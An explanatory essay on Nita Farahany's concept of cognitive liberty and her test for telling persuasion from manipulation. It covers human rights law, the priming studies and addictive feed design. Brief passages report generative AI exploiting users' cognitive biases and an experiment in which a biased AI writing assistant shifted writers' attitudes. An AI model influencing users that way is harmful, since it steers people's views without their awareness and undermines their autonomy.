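# Nita Farahany on AI manipulation, attention and freedom of thought

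## Cognitive liberty and why Farahany applies it to AI

Nita Farahany is a professor of law and philosophy at Duke University. She writes about how law and ethics should treat technologies that read, change or influence the mind. Her central proposal is a human right to cognitive liberty, meaning self-determination over one's own brain and mental experiences. She developed the idea with brain-reading devices in mind, and since 2023 she has also applied it to social media feeds and to chatbots built on generative AI, software that produces text, images or speech on request. Feeds and chatbots work by influencing people and need not read anyone's brain, but people also routinely influence one another without wronging anybody.

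Farahany studied genetics and biology before earning a law degree and a doctorate in philosophy at Duke, according to her Duke University faculty profile, *Nita A. Farahany*. President Barack Obama appointed her in 2010 to the Presidential Commission for the Study of Bioethical Issues, where she served until 2017. She is a past president of the International Neuroethics Society and has advised the US government's main brain research programme and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency. She also sits on ethics boards for companies.

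Her 2023 book *The Battle for Your Brain* is mostly a survey of existing neurotechnology. The most common kind uses electroencephalography (EEG), in which sensors in a headband or hard hat detect the tiny electrical discharges of firing neurons, and software matches the patterns to states such as tiredness or attention. In a 2024 Judicature interview with the retired federal judge Paul Grimm, also titled *The Battle for Your Brain*, Farahany said that employers already track workers' fatigue and attention this way, and that governments have used brain sensors to interrogate criminal suspects. She said the technology was very reliable for detecting broad states such as fatigue but less good at identifying words or images, though she expected that gap to close quickly.

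Farahany does not oppose neurotechnology. She said on the 80,000 Hours podcast that it could become the most empowering or the most oppressive technology society has ever introduced. One of her examples was a woman with severe depression for whom every other treatment had failed. The woman's physicians implanted electrodes that detect the firing pattern behind her worst symptoms and interrupt it. A right that only barred technology from people's brains would have denied her this treatment.

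### The definition and its parts

Farahany (2023), in *Cultivating cognitive liberty in the age of generative AI*, defines cognitive liberty as "a right to self-determination over our brains and mental experiences". It includes a right to use technologies that change one's own brain and a right against unwanted interference with one's mental privacy and freedom of thought. She interprets the first right broadly. The examples she gave Grimm of changing one's own brain included drinking a glass of wine and deciding to go to law school. She also includes a right to information about one's own brain, comparable to the heart-rate data people already get from a watch. On this view, whether altering a mind is objectionable depends on who decides to do it.

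Farahany would build the right to cognitive liberty largely out of three rights that international law already contains. Self-determination is mainly a collective or political right, and she would also make it an individual one. Privacy would explicitly include mental privacy, meaning protection against others accessing or inferring one's thoughts and feelings. Freedom of thought, which lawyers have applied mostly to religion and belief, would protect all thought from interception, manipulation and punishment. She explained to Judicature that mental privacy is a relative right, so a court may balance it against the interests of society. Because freedom of thought is absolute, she limits it to "literally what you're thinking or seeing in your mind".

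Farahany's 2023 essay cites as philosophical forebears John Stuart Mill, for whom liberty was necessary to moral progress, and John Locke, who held that people have natural rights to own and govern themselves. She says that earlier theorists of liberty overlooked the mind because they assumed that people control their own. She does not explain in the essay how she draws on each philosopher, and their ideas support somewhat different complaints. Locke's idea of self-ownership fits the complaint against an employer who collects brain data without permission, which resembles trespass. Mill's view fits the worry that a platform wears down its users' capacity to think critically, which can happen without any intrusion. But Mill also strongly defended open argument, and he would have opposed a right against manipulation that silenced persuasion.

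### Earlier uses of the term

Farahany told Grimm that she "first proposed cognitive liberty in 2012", in a pair of law review articles. She had asked whether the US Constitution's Fourth Amendment (on unreasonable searches) and Fifth Amendment (on self-incrimination) would protect a criminal defendant against the use of neuroscience to access mental states, and concluded that they probably would not. That may be right as an account of her own work, but the term is at least a decade older.

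On 17 October 2002, Wrye Sententia, director of the Center for Cognitive Liberty and Ethics, a Californian non-profit, addressed the President's Council on Bioethics, which advised George W. Bush. According to the council's transcript, *Public Comments* (2002), she called cognitive liberty "an essential human right" and based it on the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and the US Bill of Rights. Her two principles were that nobody should be forced to use drugs or technologies that act on the brain, and that nobody should be prosecuted for using them, provided in both cases that they do not endanger others. Farahany describes the two sides of cognitive liberty in nearly the same words. Sententia then presented the idea in an academic journal, in *Neuroethical Considerations* (2004).

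The early movement was much concerned with drugs. The lawyer Richard Glen Boire, who ran the centre with Sententia, had earlier launched a society for cognitive liberty. His announcement of it, *Introducing The Alchemind Society*, attacked the laws against psychedelics and marijuana as violations of what it means to be free. Boire had also already appealed to Mill, reading *On Liberty* as a founding text against prohibition. The centre filed a brief in *Sell v. United States*, a Supreme Court case about forcibly medicating a defendant to make him fit for trial. *Cognitive Compelling Interests*, an article in the Columbia Law Review, cites that brief as one of the few discussions of which limits on cognitive liberty a state might justify.

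The phrase and the two-sided structure predate Farahany, but she made two additions. Sententia's testimony was about keeping government out of individual choices, and Farahany applied the idea to companies as well. She also divided it among existing rights of different strengths, which gives lawyers existing rights to argue from but makes her proposal depend heavily on how they interpret freedom of thought.

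### Freedom of thought in human rights law

Article 18 of the Universal Declaration of Human Rights and Article 18(1) of the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights protect freedom of thought, along with freedom of conscience and religion. Lawyers distinguish the *forum internum*, a person's inner realm, from the *forum externum*, where people speak, worship and act. A state may restrict conduct in the outer realm by law when necessary to protect public safety, order, health, morals or the rights of others. It may never interfere with thought, even in a public emergency. This is probably because the permitted grounds for restriction mostly concern effects on other people, and a thought that nobody utters or acts on doesn't affect anyone else. The drafters of the Declaration also regarded freedom of thought as basic, and René Cassin, the French delegate, called it "the origin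 of all other rights".

Although the right is strong, it has constrained states little because courts have hardly used it. Shaheed (2021), in *Freedom of thought*, counted more than 100 national constitutions that recognise it. Yet the Human Rights Committee, which monitors the Covenant, had with one possible exception decided such complaints under other rights, and the European Court of Human Rights had also avoided the question. Ahmed Shaheed was then the UN Special Rapporteur on freedom of religion or belief, an independent expert who reports to the UN. His report to the General Assembly was the first attempt within the UN system to explain comprehensively what the right contains. It surveys opinion, drawing on consultations and written submissions, including Farahany's, and makes recommendations. It does not bind states, and Shaheed himself asked the UN's human rights bodies to go further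 and adopt a general comment, the usual form for an authoritative reading of a treaty.

Shaheed proposed four attributes of the right. People may keep their thoughts to themselves. Nobody may punish them for their thoughts, whether or not the punisher has guessed them correctly. Nobody may alter their thoughts by impermissible means. States should foster conditions for free thought, for instance through education and access to information. The fourth is the most disputed, since some of the people he consulted feared that governments would use this duty as an excuse for propaganda.

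Shaheed separated three kinds of alteration. Coercion works through force or threats. Modification directly changes brain chemistry or function, and may violate the right when the person has not given free and informed consent. Manipulation engages and controls a person's psychological processes. He looked for possible violations in seven fields, including torture, surveillance, education, mental health treatment and digital technology. His examples include re-education camps in Xinjiang and forced medication. On digital technology, he cited five experiments in the United States and India in which researchers changed the order of search results and shifted undecided voters' preferences by 20 per cent or more. The experiments did not measure how search engines have affected any real election.

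An absolute right causes problems when manipulation is defined broadly. If manipulation means any deliberate attempt to shape what people think by psychological means, then a parent coaxing a child to eat vegetables is manipulating, and so is a candidate giving a speech. A court could find an interference with freedom of expression or privacy justified because it was slight or served a good end. It can't do that with an absolute right. Every case that meets the definition is a violation, so the definition alone determines which kinds of influence are allowed.

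Shaheed noted that people constantly influence one another's thoughts, and that the Covenant's drafters did not count "moral or intellectual persuasion" as coercion. He said the line between permissible and impermissible influence would have to be drawn case by case, based on factors such as consent and concealment. He also relayed experts' warning that hasty laws banning every alteration of thought might restrict legitimate persuasion and medical innovation.

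Farahany defines thought narrowly, which keeps the absolute right to freedom of thought small enough to be workable. In Shaheed's consultations she described a thought as a product of cognition with "rich" or "substantive" content, distinct from emotions, inclinations and preferences. This definition fits poorly with her later argument, because feeds and advertisements work largely on inclinations and preferences. If those are not thoughts, much of what she objects to on platforms does not affect freedom of thought, and she would have to base her objection on individual self-determination or mental privacy. Others whom Shaheed consulted held that emotions are an integral part of thinking. Their view would bring feeds within the right, but it would also make most advertising suspect.

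She has acknowledged that the line is hard to draw. She told Judicature that advertisers have always tried to influence people and that magazines have legally printed airbrushed photographs for years. Treating a social media filter differently would require evidence that it affects young people differently, and the companies hold most of the data.

### From brain devices to feeds and chatbots

Farahany could have avoided much of this by confining cognitive liberty to brain sensors, where it already gives fairly clear answers. A former Chilean senator bought a consumer brain device and sued over what its maker did with his data. By her account, Chile's Supreme Court held that the company had needed his explicit consent to use the data for scientific or other purposes. The case was about who had taken what data and whether he had agreed.

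Farahany applies cognitive liberty beyond neurotechnology because she sees the same business at work in each case. Companies collect data to learn how people think and feel, and a brain sensor would give them a more direct source of it. She told Grimm that a firm begins by matching advertisements to people's interests and ends by changing those interests. In the book, neurotechnology served as the ultimate threat to cognitive liberty, the case in which anyone can see what there is to lose, but she had never thought it was the only threat.

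In a December 2023 interview with the online magazine proto.life, Farahany argued that governments do not need separate rules for neurotechnology, social media and generative AI, because the three raise a common set of problems. Social media companies use recommender systems, software that predicts what will hold a user's interest and selects what they see next, in ways that encourage compulsive use. Developers of generative AI exploit people's cognitive biases by making their products look and sound human. Makers of brain devices may pass data to employers and governments for surveillance. Farahany thinks legislators who write rules for one technology at a time will always be late, and that they will agree more easily on principles that cover all these technologies.

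Under Farahany's plan, international bodies would first update the three rights, and national authorities would then apply them. The US Federal Trade Commission, which polices unfair business practices, would treat the mental manipulation of users as one such practice. Farahany was more specific than usual here, saying the agency should pursue practices designed to induce compulsion and cause harm. This rule is much narrower than an absolute right, which would not require victims to show harm. It looks more like consumer protection than freedom of thought, and it is probably easier to apply.

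Her interviewer objected that treating social media and generative AI together might give social media companies a reprieve just as Congress was increasing pressure on them. Farahany disagreed. She said the platforms were the most advanced at capturing attention and would remain the first target, while few people yet knew what to do about the same features in generative AI. Aza Raskin, co-founder of the Center for Humane Technology and the other guest, supported her. He described social media as humanity's "first contact with AI", an AI that only chose what people saw and did damage by maximising engagement. He said generative AI exploits the same attention with far more powerful tools.

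A common framework is more useful for explaining what is at stake than for setting rules. Consent resolves many of the questions about whether a company may read someone's brain, but far fewer about whether it may hold their attention, because a person can agree to use a feed and still be manipulated by it. A single right may well need different tests for reading a mind and for influencing one.

The permissive side of the right also applies to generative AI. For her June 2023 essay, Farahany tried GPT-4, then among the most capable models available, on tasks such as summarising scientific papers. It led her to useful human sources, but it also made up facts. She called for rights against mental manipulation and more openness about machine-made content, but she did not suggest that people avoid the tools. She favoured continuing assessment with safeguards, an approach she took from the late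 philosopher John Arras, her colleague on the bioethics commission.

Her work at Duke now follows the same broad plan. Duke Science & Society's *The Cognitive Futures Lab* describes a group that studies AI alongside neurotechnology and lab-grown neural tissue under the heading of cognitive liberty. Her spring 2026 seminar, Duke Law School's *Advanced Topics in AI Law and Policy*, covered AI technologies that affect mental privacy, cognitive autonomy and psychological wellbeing, with readings from consumer protection to constitutional law. Duke Today's *Nita Farahany Wants to Protect Our Brain Data* reported that January that she had opened the class to the public through her newsletter. Early on, her students examined the difference between collecting a person's biometric data and using it to infer their state of mind, since whoever can make that inference may then use it to shape what the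 person wants.

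## Where persuasion ends and manipulation begins

Any rule against mental manipulation has to separate it from ordinary persuasion. Farahany proposes a way to do so in a chapter of *The Battle for Your Brain*, which WIRED excerpted in March 2023. In a Carnegie Council interview on the day the book came out, she admitted to Wendell Wallach that the line is hard to draw, since she was trying to persuade his listeners as she spoke. She asks whether people can still do what they want after being influenced, while many writers on the subject look at how the influence gets into the mind.

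### Frankfurt's addict

Farahany starts from the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's 1971 example of a drug addict who hates his addiction. The addict wants the drug, but he also wants not to want it. This second desire is a higher-order desire, because it is about another desire, and Frankfurt thought that caring which desires one acts on is part of being a person. When the addict gives in, he does something he wants to do, but he acts on a desire he would gladly be rid of.

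Frankfurt distinguished freedom of action (being able to do what one wants) from freedom of the will (being able to have the will one wants). An addict with a ready supply has plenty of freedom of action but very little freedom of the will. Farahany builds her account on freedom of action, but she uses the term for something more demanding, the ability to act on the desires one endorses. This is close to what Frankfurt called freedom of the will. She does not require that a desire arise without outside influence, a standard nobody's desires meet.

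Her argument then runs roughly as follows. Other people and the surroundings constantly shape what a person wants, mostly without the person noticing. If unnoticed influence were enough for manipulation, much of ordinary social life would violate freedom of thought, and a right that allows no exceptions can't be that broad. The addict's case suggests that manipulation is wrong instead because it takes away a person's ability to act on desires they endorse. So influence becomes manipulation when it takes that ability away and, Farahany adds, when the person exerting it means to do harm.

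The addict's case does not support the addition about harm, because he is just as stuck whether his dealer wishes him ill or only wants his money.

### Hidden influence and the priming studies

Farahany contrasts her view with those of several writers who, by her account, all treat manipulation as hidden influence that bypasses conscious thought. Gerald Dworkin wrote about personal autonomy; Daniel Susser, Beate Roessler and Helen Nissenbaum about manipulation online; and Andrea Lavazza, and Marcello Ienca with Roberto Andorno, about protecting the mind from neurotechnology. Their view of manipulation is attractive because people can argue with a sales pitch when they recognise it.

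Farahany objects that everyday influences are mostly in plain view and still work without people noticing. She also told Wallach that people have no separate unconscious mind for marketers to reach. They have one mind, which takes in cues of all kinds, so "bypassing the conscious mind" doesn't describe a distinct kind of influence. Her objection is strong against the view that being hidden is enough to make an influence manipulative, but weaker against Susser, Roessler and Nissenbaum. They also require that the manipulator target and exploit weaknesses in a person's decision-making, so a logo that happens to put somebody in a creative mood would not meet their definition.

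The logo example comes from *Automatic Effects of Brand Exposure on Motivated Behavior* (Fitzsimons, Chartrand and Fitzsimons, 2008). The researchers flashed Apple or IBM logos at 341 students for 13 milliseconds at a time while the students added up numbers on a screen. The students then listed unusual uses for a brick. The Apple group came up with 7.68 uses on average and the IBM group with 6.10, and no student reported seeing a logo. Because each class section saw only one brand, the researchers ran a smaller version with 117 people assigned at random. The Apple group again outscored the IBM group, but its lead over a group that saw no logo was not statistically significant by the usual standard. In a later experiment, 73 people put photographs in order, and for some of them the last set included a computer with a visible Apple or IBM logo. The Apple logo made a difference only to people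 who already cared about being creative.

Farahany doesn't distinguish between the two experiments, but her objection depends on the difference. A logo that appears for 13 milliseconds is a hidden influence by anyone's definition, so that experiment can't show that visible influences work unnoticed. Only the photograph experiment is relevant to that claim, and it was much smaller.

Both experiments draw on research into priming, the idea that a passing cue can set off related behaviour, and that research has held up poorly. One of its founding studies reported that students walked more slowly after reading words about old age. According to Replication Index's *Elderly Priming* (2026), the original result came from two studies of 30 people each and was implausibly large compared with later findings. A 1998 comparison found an effect about a quarter to a third as large, which was not statistically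 significant, and a 2012 team failed to reproduce the original result.

Mac Giolla, Karlsson and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluating the Replicability of Social Priming Studies*, gathered 70 close replications of 49 priming findings. When the team included an author of the original study, 12 of 18 attempts succeeded. Independent teams made 52 attempts and none succeeded, with an average effect of practically zero. The review therefore contains no successful independent replication of the Apple study. A 2023 meta-analysis that Mac Giolla and colleagues discuss pooled the wider literature and concluded instead that priming is real. The independent replications are better evidence, because if journals mostly publish positive results, pooling those results preserves the bias, and statistical corrections remove it only imperfectly.

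Subliminal advertising has an even worse record. Huestegge's *Effects of subliminal brand priming on subsequent consumer choice* reports a failure to replicate. It traces the subject's fame to 1957, when James Vicary announced that flashing brand messages during films had swayed audiences' choices of popcorn and cola. He had made up the results, but they still influenced legislation.

Farahany also cites studies from 2007 in which asking people about a vice made them more likely to indulge in it. Such experiments ask only some participants the question, then compare how the two groups behave. Wood, Conner and colleagues (2015), in *The Impact of Asking Intention or Self-Prediction Questions on Subsequent Behavior*, pooled 116 such tests and found a small effect of 0.24 standard deviations. The effect was larger for socially desirable and less risky behaviour, so the result gives weaker support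 to an example about vices.

The effect was even smaller in later trials. Miles, Rodrigues and colleagues (2020), in *Asking questions changes health-related behavior*, put it at 0.06 across 43 trials with more than 100,000 participants. The estimate was −0.02 in the six trials whose researchers had registered their plans in advance, and 0.03 for drinking, both indistinguishable from zero. These trials did not repeat the 2007 experiments, but they give little reason to expect much from them.

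Farahany's argument doesn't depend on either set of studies. She needs to show only that people often don't notice what is influencing them, and there are better examples of this. *AI Manipulation and Individual Autonomy* (Cheong, 2024) describes an experiment in which more than 1,500 people wrote about social media with help from an AI writing assistant that was biased for or against it. The assistant's suggestions appeared openly as people wrote, and they shifted both the writing and the writers' later attitudes.

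The failed replications still weaken her argument somewhat. If passing cues have almost no effect, hidden influence works less often in daily life than she supposes. A defender of the hidden-influence view could then forbid the kind that works without forbidding much of ordinary social life.

### Two versions of the test

The strict version of Farahany's test has two conditions. The influencer must make it "exceedingly difficult to act consistently with our desires", and must intend actual harm. Elsewhere in the chapter, she suggests more loosely that a company puts the right at risk when it makes a product that people find nearly impossible to resist. This version does not mention intent. The two versions give different results when a company makes something compulsive without wishing to hurt anybody, which is probably the usual case.

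In his UN report, Shaheed had suggested weighing four factors: whether the person consented, whether the influence was concealed, whether the influencer held much greater power, and whether there was harm. Farahany's strict test keeps only harm and adds the requirement that the influencer intended it. Her test is easier to use with an absolute right because it gives a yes-or-no answer. Shaheed's factors can conflict, and he did not say how much each should count.

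One of her cases is the candy that shops put beside the checkout, where people buy on impulse. A shopper who is avoiding sugar can usually pay and leave, so the display is acceptable under either version of her test. The case is less clear under Shaheed's factors, because the shopper never agreed to the display, but any adult can see what it is for and most people suffer little harm. Much depends on the word "exceedingly" and on whose difficulty counts. Wine by the till is a mild temptation to most customers but a serious one to a recovering alcoholic. Farahany would have to say whether a shop should plan for the typical customer or the most vulnerable one.

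Neuromarketing is harder to classify as persuasion or manipulation. Firms record volunteers' brain activity while showing them advertisements, then revise the advertisements until they get the brain response they want, regardless of what the volunteers say they like. Farahany told Wallach that she did not think current practice violated freedom of thought or interfered with mental privacy. She saw it as little different from older marketing and "generally aimed at trying to give people more of what they want". But she acknowledged that someone could use it for purposes that society would consider wrong.

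Farahany's verdict is reasonable for most advertisements, since people can still refuse the product after seeing a well-tested commercial. But her reason, that neuromarketing gives people more of what they want, is hard to reconcile with Frankfurt, because a dealer also gives an addict more of what he wants. A brain scan may show interest or pleasure, but not whether the viewer is glad to feel it. People are more likely to reveal their higher-order desires in what they say about themselves, which neuromarketers disregard when it disagrees with the scan. By her own account of freedom, Farahany should worry more about a company that optimises for the brain's response than about one that asks its customers what they would like.

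### Profit and falsehood

The requirement of intended harm would exempt most companies. In a 2023 proto.life interview alongside Farahany, Aza Raskin said that most of the terrible things that have happened with social media did not come from bad actors: "it's just companies pursuing advertising". A company whose platform holds people's attention against their better judgement wants their time and has no intention of harming them.

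Farahany would do better to specify the harm than to drop intent altogether, as her looser version does. Without an intent requirement, a thriller that keeps a reader up until three in the morning could look like a threat to human rights. If losing the ability to stop is itself a harm, then a company that sets out to make stopping difficult intends harm, even if it hopes its users stay healthy. Her statement to proto.life that regulators should pursue practices "designed to induce compulsion and cause harm" can be read this way. She could also count knowledge as well as purpose, as much of the law does. That would cover a company that knows from its own data that users are trying and failing to quit, but leaves the feature in place.

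Cheong goes further and defines AI manipulation without reference to intent. A model can steer its users because of biases in its training data that no developer planned, and the effect on the users is the same as if the steering were deliberate. This solves Raskin's problem, but Cheong's definition covers any subtle influence on thoughts or decisions that the user is not fully aware of, and Farahany was trying to avoid a definition that broad.

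Disinformation is a hard case for the other condition. Farahany discusses the "Disinformation Dozen", twelve people whom the Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, blamed in 2021 for most of the anti-vaccine content it had sampled on Facebook and Twitter. Suppose a reader believes one of their false claims and refuses a vaccine. The reader wants to stay healthy, endorses that desire and acts on it without difficulty. The reader's self-control is intact, and the choice goes wrong because the belief is false. Intent is also uncertain, because someone who spreads a false claim may believe it or may be selling something.

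Farahany's best reply is that acting consistently with a desire means more than being motivated by it. Someone who wants to be healthy but unknowingly does something unhealthy has, in a sense, failed to act consistently with that desire. Her test would then cover deception, but it would also cover honest mistakes, since a doctor who gives bad advice in good faith defeats the patient's aims just as thoroughly. Intent would be nearly all that separates manipulation from error, and it was already the weaker of her two conditions.

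Farahany could instead treat deception as a separate wrong, as the legal scholar Helen Norton does. In Norton's definitions, which Cheong summarises, deception misrepresents facts, while manipulation exploits weaknesses and need not involve a false claim. Norton also describes manipulation as covert influence for the speaker's own advantage, which would cover a profit-seeking company without proof of malice. Separating the two wrongs is probably the cleaner solution, and it would mean that much of what the Disinformation Dozen did was wrong for reasons that Farahany's test does not describe.

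### Dreams, consent and changed desires

Farahany's most revealing case is an advertising experiment by the brewer Coors. She told Wallach that Coors could not get a place at the Super Bowl, so it looked for another way to reach people and approached a researcher who studied dream incubation, the practice of steering what people dream about. In the drowsy period just after waking, participants heard a soundscape or saw images of mountains and water, then fell asleep again. When they woke again, they reported dreams of mountains, water and refreshment that they associated with Coors. The evidence is slight because it consists of people's own reports of their dreams, and dreaming about these things does not mean that someone will buy the beer.

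Farahany found the idea chilling, but she said she would not object if somebody consented to dream incubation for therapy "or really for any purpose". She worried about its use without full consent. For example, a watch could detect that its wearer was half awake, and a bedside speaker could then play an advertisement or a political message.

Most people would share that reaction, but her test does not explain it. A person who wakes up with warm feelings about Coors can still order something else, and Coors wants to sell beer, not to injure anybody, so the case meets neither condition of the strict test. It doesn't involve a nearly irresistible product either. The case turns on consent, which neither version of the test mentions. But consent can't be the whole explanation, because she tolerates neuromarketed advertisements while accepting that the people who see them have not consented to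 them.

Unlike a sleeper, a television viewer can look away, laugh at the advertisement or remember that beer is fattening. But to object to dream advertising on this ground is to object that it bypasses conscious thought, which is the view Farahany set out to reject. Shaheed's factors apply more easily, since the sleeper has not agreed to the message and does not know about it. Farahany could reasonably accept a second kind of manipulation, in which someone acts on a person who cannot respond, but she would then have to give up the claim that bypassing conscious thought never matters.

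Her account also has trouble with influence that succeeds completely. She told Wallach that TikTok's algorithm learns a person's preferences and biases and supplies more of the same until it becomes "their entire world", changing their views in the process. Suppose that after a year of this a user wants what the feed provides and is content to want it. The feed then has no conflicting desire to override. Frankfurt also described this kind of case, the willing addict, who is as dependent as the unwilling one but has no wish to be otherwise. If manipulation means blocking the desires a person endorses, a company can avoid the charge by changing those desires as well.

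One reply is that this seldom happens. Fitzsimons and colleagues held that a prime can only activate goals a person already has, and the Apple logo in their study had no effect on people who did not care about creativity. But priming studies have replicated poorly, and a few minutes with a photograph is weak evidence about the effects of years with a feed. A stronger reply is to ask whether the person would still endorse the desire after learning how it came about. Someone whose friend talked them into loving opera usually would, but someone who learned that a company had cultivated a grievance in them to sell advertising might not. This seems the right question, but it concerns how an influence worked on a person, and Farahany wanted a test based only on what the person could still do.

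*Why we turn to AI systems*, a 2026 proposal from the Centre for Future Generations, a European think tank, defends "cognitive integrity", the capacity to attend, decide and think critically for oneself and to act on one's own goals. It accepts that outside influence is part of human development, but requires that influence work in ways people could in principle notice, judge by their own goals and challenge. The influencing system must also not exploit superior knowledge of a person's cognitive weaknesses, or its power over that person, in ways that bypass deliberation.

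Adding "in principle" resolves much of Farahany's objection to the hidden-influence view. A shopper may not notice a candy display's influence but could, whereas nobody can evaluate a soundscape while asleep. Under the proposal, a regulator would not have to prove malice and could act on a harmful design feature before anyone had a diagnosable illness. The proposal works less well once a feed has changed a person's desires, because that person will evaluate the feed by the goals it shaped. "Noticeable in principle" could also apply to almost any technique, because people could notice it once someone had explained it to them.

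Awareness does little to help Frankfurt's unwilling addict, who knows what the drug is doing and takes it anyway. Many people could describe fairly well how an app keeps them scrolling, yet they keep scrolling. Farahany's test fits these people better than it fits the sleeper or the misinformed reader, because they endorse a desire that they find very hard to act on.

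## Addictive design and the capture of attention

Farahany describes two ways platforms act on people. Recommender systems influence what people see and, over time, what they want. Autoplay, likes and notifications keep people watching or bring them back. Her test for manipulation is whether people can still act on the desires they endorse, which fits the second way much better than the first. In interviews, she usually condemns both together.

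### How a feed learns

A person using TikTok finishes some videos and skips others. In a podcast interview early in 2026, Farahany told Spivey Consulting, a law school admissions firm, that even the pause before a person scrolls on is data about their mind, as is what they type and buy. The software infers preferences and biases from these signals, and she told Carnegie Council that its inferences improve within minutes to hours. The platform then sorts users by these inferences and picks their next videos to match. Their reactions improve the next round of inferences, until one interest or opinion seems to be everywhere.

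Farahany gave Spivey two examples from her seminar. A TikTok trend about what makes someone a "girl's girl" had changed how one student judged her friends, until she questioned it and stopped judging them that way. Her friends all knew the trend, but others in the seminar had never heard of it. Another student's feed was full of exercises for back and leg pain, and that student now did them every morning. Both feeds changed behaviour, one of them probably for the better, by influencing what the students wanted, much as a group of friends might. Nothing in either story suggests that the student was unable to stop.

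The other features make it harder to stop. Autoplay starts the next video without waiting for a choice from the viewer, who then has to act to stop watching. The like button exploits a craving for social reciprocity, and people come back to see who has responded. Farahany also says that platforms bunch notifications together in a way that addicts people. She doesn't explain how this works, but presumably when several notifications arrive at once after an hour of silence, people learn that any check of their phone might bring a reward.

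After listing these features for Carnegie Council, she concluded that "our brains are being manipulated all the time". She also told Spivey's host flatly that he was being manipulated. She did not apply her own test's two conditions, extreme difficulty and intended harm, in either interview. She came closer to noticing the problem when she proposed a small meter in the corner of the screen showing how manipulative a feed was. She then suggested dropping the "normative term" and reporting only, for instance, how far the feed had veered to the right. That would be easier to measure, but a politically balanced feed can still be very hard to stop scrolling.

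### Checking Instagram every five minutes

*The Battle for Your Brain* gives the example of an Instagram user who wants to stop checking the app every five minutes, but notifications keep drawing them back. This user resembles Frankfurt's unwilling addict.

It is less clear whether checking less is "exceedingly difficult". Hardly anybody qualifies if the phrase means that no practical way out exists, since users can switch off notifications or delete the app. But some people do sincerely try to cut down and repeatedly fail, which is another way to read the phrase. Farahany told Spivey that she herself uses an app called BePresent, which blocks her phone according to limits she sets in advance and requires several steps to override. She said the pause has substantially helped her act on her own preferences, though she sometimes overrides the block to watch one more embroidery video.

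If a few extra taps restore most of Farahany's control, then her phone never had a very strong hold on her. But her experience also suggests that the missing pause caused much of the difficulty, and a company could easily put it back. Her test would probably work better if it measured how much difficulty a design adds and how easily the company could remove it. A regulator could assess that by comparing two versions of a product, without deciding how much willpower an Instagram user should have.

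Intent to harm is hard to show here, as it is for any company that only wants people's time. Internal research might show that a company knew what its design was doing, and although knowledge is different from intent, courts in 2026 often found it sufficient.

### What the evidence shows about compulsion

Farahany told proto.life in 2023 that, according to studies, short videos chosen for the individual viewer are "far more addictive" than videos popular in the viewer's region. She did not name the studies. The closest match is a 2021 experiment by Su, Zhou, Gong and colleagues, summarised in *A Systematic Review of Structural and Functional MRI Studies*. Thirty TikTok users, with an average age of 23.7, watched videos in a brain scanner. Some videos came from their own TikTok recommendations. Others were videos that TikTok recommends to new users, which are not personalised but are not regional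 favourites either.

The personalised videos produced more activity in parts of the default mode network, which is active when people think about themselves or let their minds wander, and in the ventral tegmental area, part of the brain's reward system. Farahany was probably referring to the second result when she spoke of the motivation-reward system locking viewers in. But the reward system also responds to food and music, and simply liking the personalised videos better would probably produce the same result. Participants were asked to watch the videos, not to try to stop, so the scans don't show whether they felt enjoyment or compulsion.

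By 2026 Farahany was making a stronger claim, telling Spivey that when people watch short videos picked by a recommender, their capacity for freedom of action "gets turned off". The 2021 experiment does little to support this, because personalised videos also raised activity in the lateral prefrontal cortex, which helps people control their behaviour. A newer study by Yuzheng Hu's team at Zhejiang University fits her claim better. The team scanned 56 young adults as they freely watched short videos, and ThePrint reported that activity in two control regions, the dorsolateral prefrontal cortex and the dorsal anterior cingulate cortex, fell during videos that people liked and finished. In *Short-video viewing temporarily shuts down cognitive control networks, study finds*, Setionago (2026) more cautiously describes the effect as a possible temporary quieting and notes that these platforms can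 be harmless for many people.

Another experiment in *Medial prefrontal cortex and anteromedial thalamus interaction regulates goal-directed behavior* had mixed results. Compared with rest, TikTok's suggestions lowered activity in the dorsal anterior cingulate but raised it in the frontoparietal network, which also supports control. Clips the researchers assembled at random activated similar regions. Even a consistent drop in activity in control regions would not prove that viewers had lost control, because someone absorbed in a film has little reason to exercise self-control and may still get up when the doorbell rings.

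Better evidence would come from people who try to cut down. The 2021 team also gave TikTok users a questionnaire and estimated that about 5.9 per cent might have significant problematic use. By that estimate, most users are not addicted in any useful sense, although 5.9 per cent of a billion users would be 59 million people. Users with more symptoms had less self-control. The app may have weakened it, or people with weak self-control may be more likely to develop problematic use.

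Researchers have studied users far more than platform design. A University of Bayreuth review of 42 studies with nearly 30,000 participants, reported by DW in 2026, lists personalisation as one of three features common to short-video platforms. But *Influencing factors of short-form video addiction among Chinese university students* found only three studies on how platforms themselves contribute to addiction, two of them on personalised recommendations. A May 2026 imaging paper, *Association between usage intensity of short video platforms and altered brain function*, still describes the neural basis of the effects of heavy use as unclear.

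The word "addiction" also implies something more specific than heavy use. Gunschera and colleagues (2026) ask whether social media engages the same motivational processes as established addictions. They draw on a theory in which wanting a drug and liking it are separate processes in the brain, and repeated use changes the systems behind wanting. An addict can therefore crave a drug that gives little pleasure. If social media worked this way, heavy users should feel a growing urge to use the app without enjoying it more. Farahany's argument does not depend on this. A person can enjoy an evening on TikTok and still regret it, and that regret is enough for the conflict that interests her. She could say "compulsive use" instead with little change to her argument, and she would avoid a medical claim that the evidence does not yet support.

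Evidence of harm doesn't settle the question of compulsion either, because a product can make people miserable without being hard to quit, or the reverse. In *Is an algorithm speech?* (2026), a written version of one of her classes, Farahany calls the evidence on social media harms "contested but growing". She contrasts Jonathan Haidt, who considers it damning, with Amy Orben, who thinks the effects are small but also says that waiting for certainty serves the industry. She adds that Meta's own scientists found causal evidence of harm in a study called Project Mercury, which the company did not publish. If so, that is serious evidence about what Meta knew.

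### TikTok and cognitive warfare

Farahany also treats addictive design as a national security issue. In Guardian articles in 2023 and 2024, she argued that it could be used for political mobilisation and "cognitive warfare". She explained the term to Carnegie Council by citing a NATO-sponsored report that describes the human mind as a sixth domain of warfare. Her examples included propaganda on social media and the Cambridge Analytica affair, in which a political consultancy used Facebook data to target voters. An app that people open many times a day gives its owner a large audience and detailed knowledge of what influences each user.

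In March 2024, Congress was considering a bill to force TikTok's Chinese parent, ByteDance, to sell the app. TikTok urged its American users to phone their representatives, and calls quickly flooded congressional offices. The appeal mobilised users, but it is weak evidence of manipulation in Farahany's sense, because they could see who was asking and what for. Newspapers and trade unions make the same kind of appeal. A hidden change to the recommendations would be more troubling, because users could not tell that anyone was trying to persuade them. A foreign government could order such a change, but that possibility is not evidence that one has done so.

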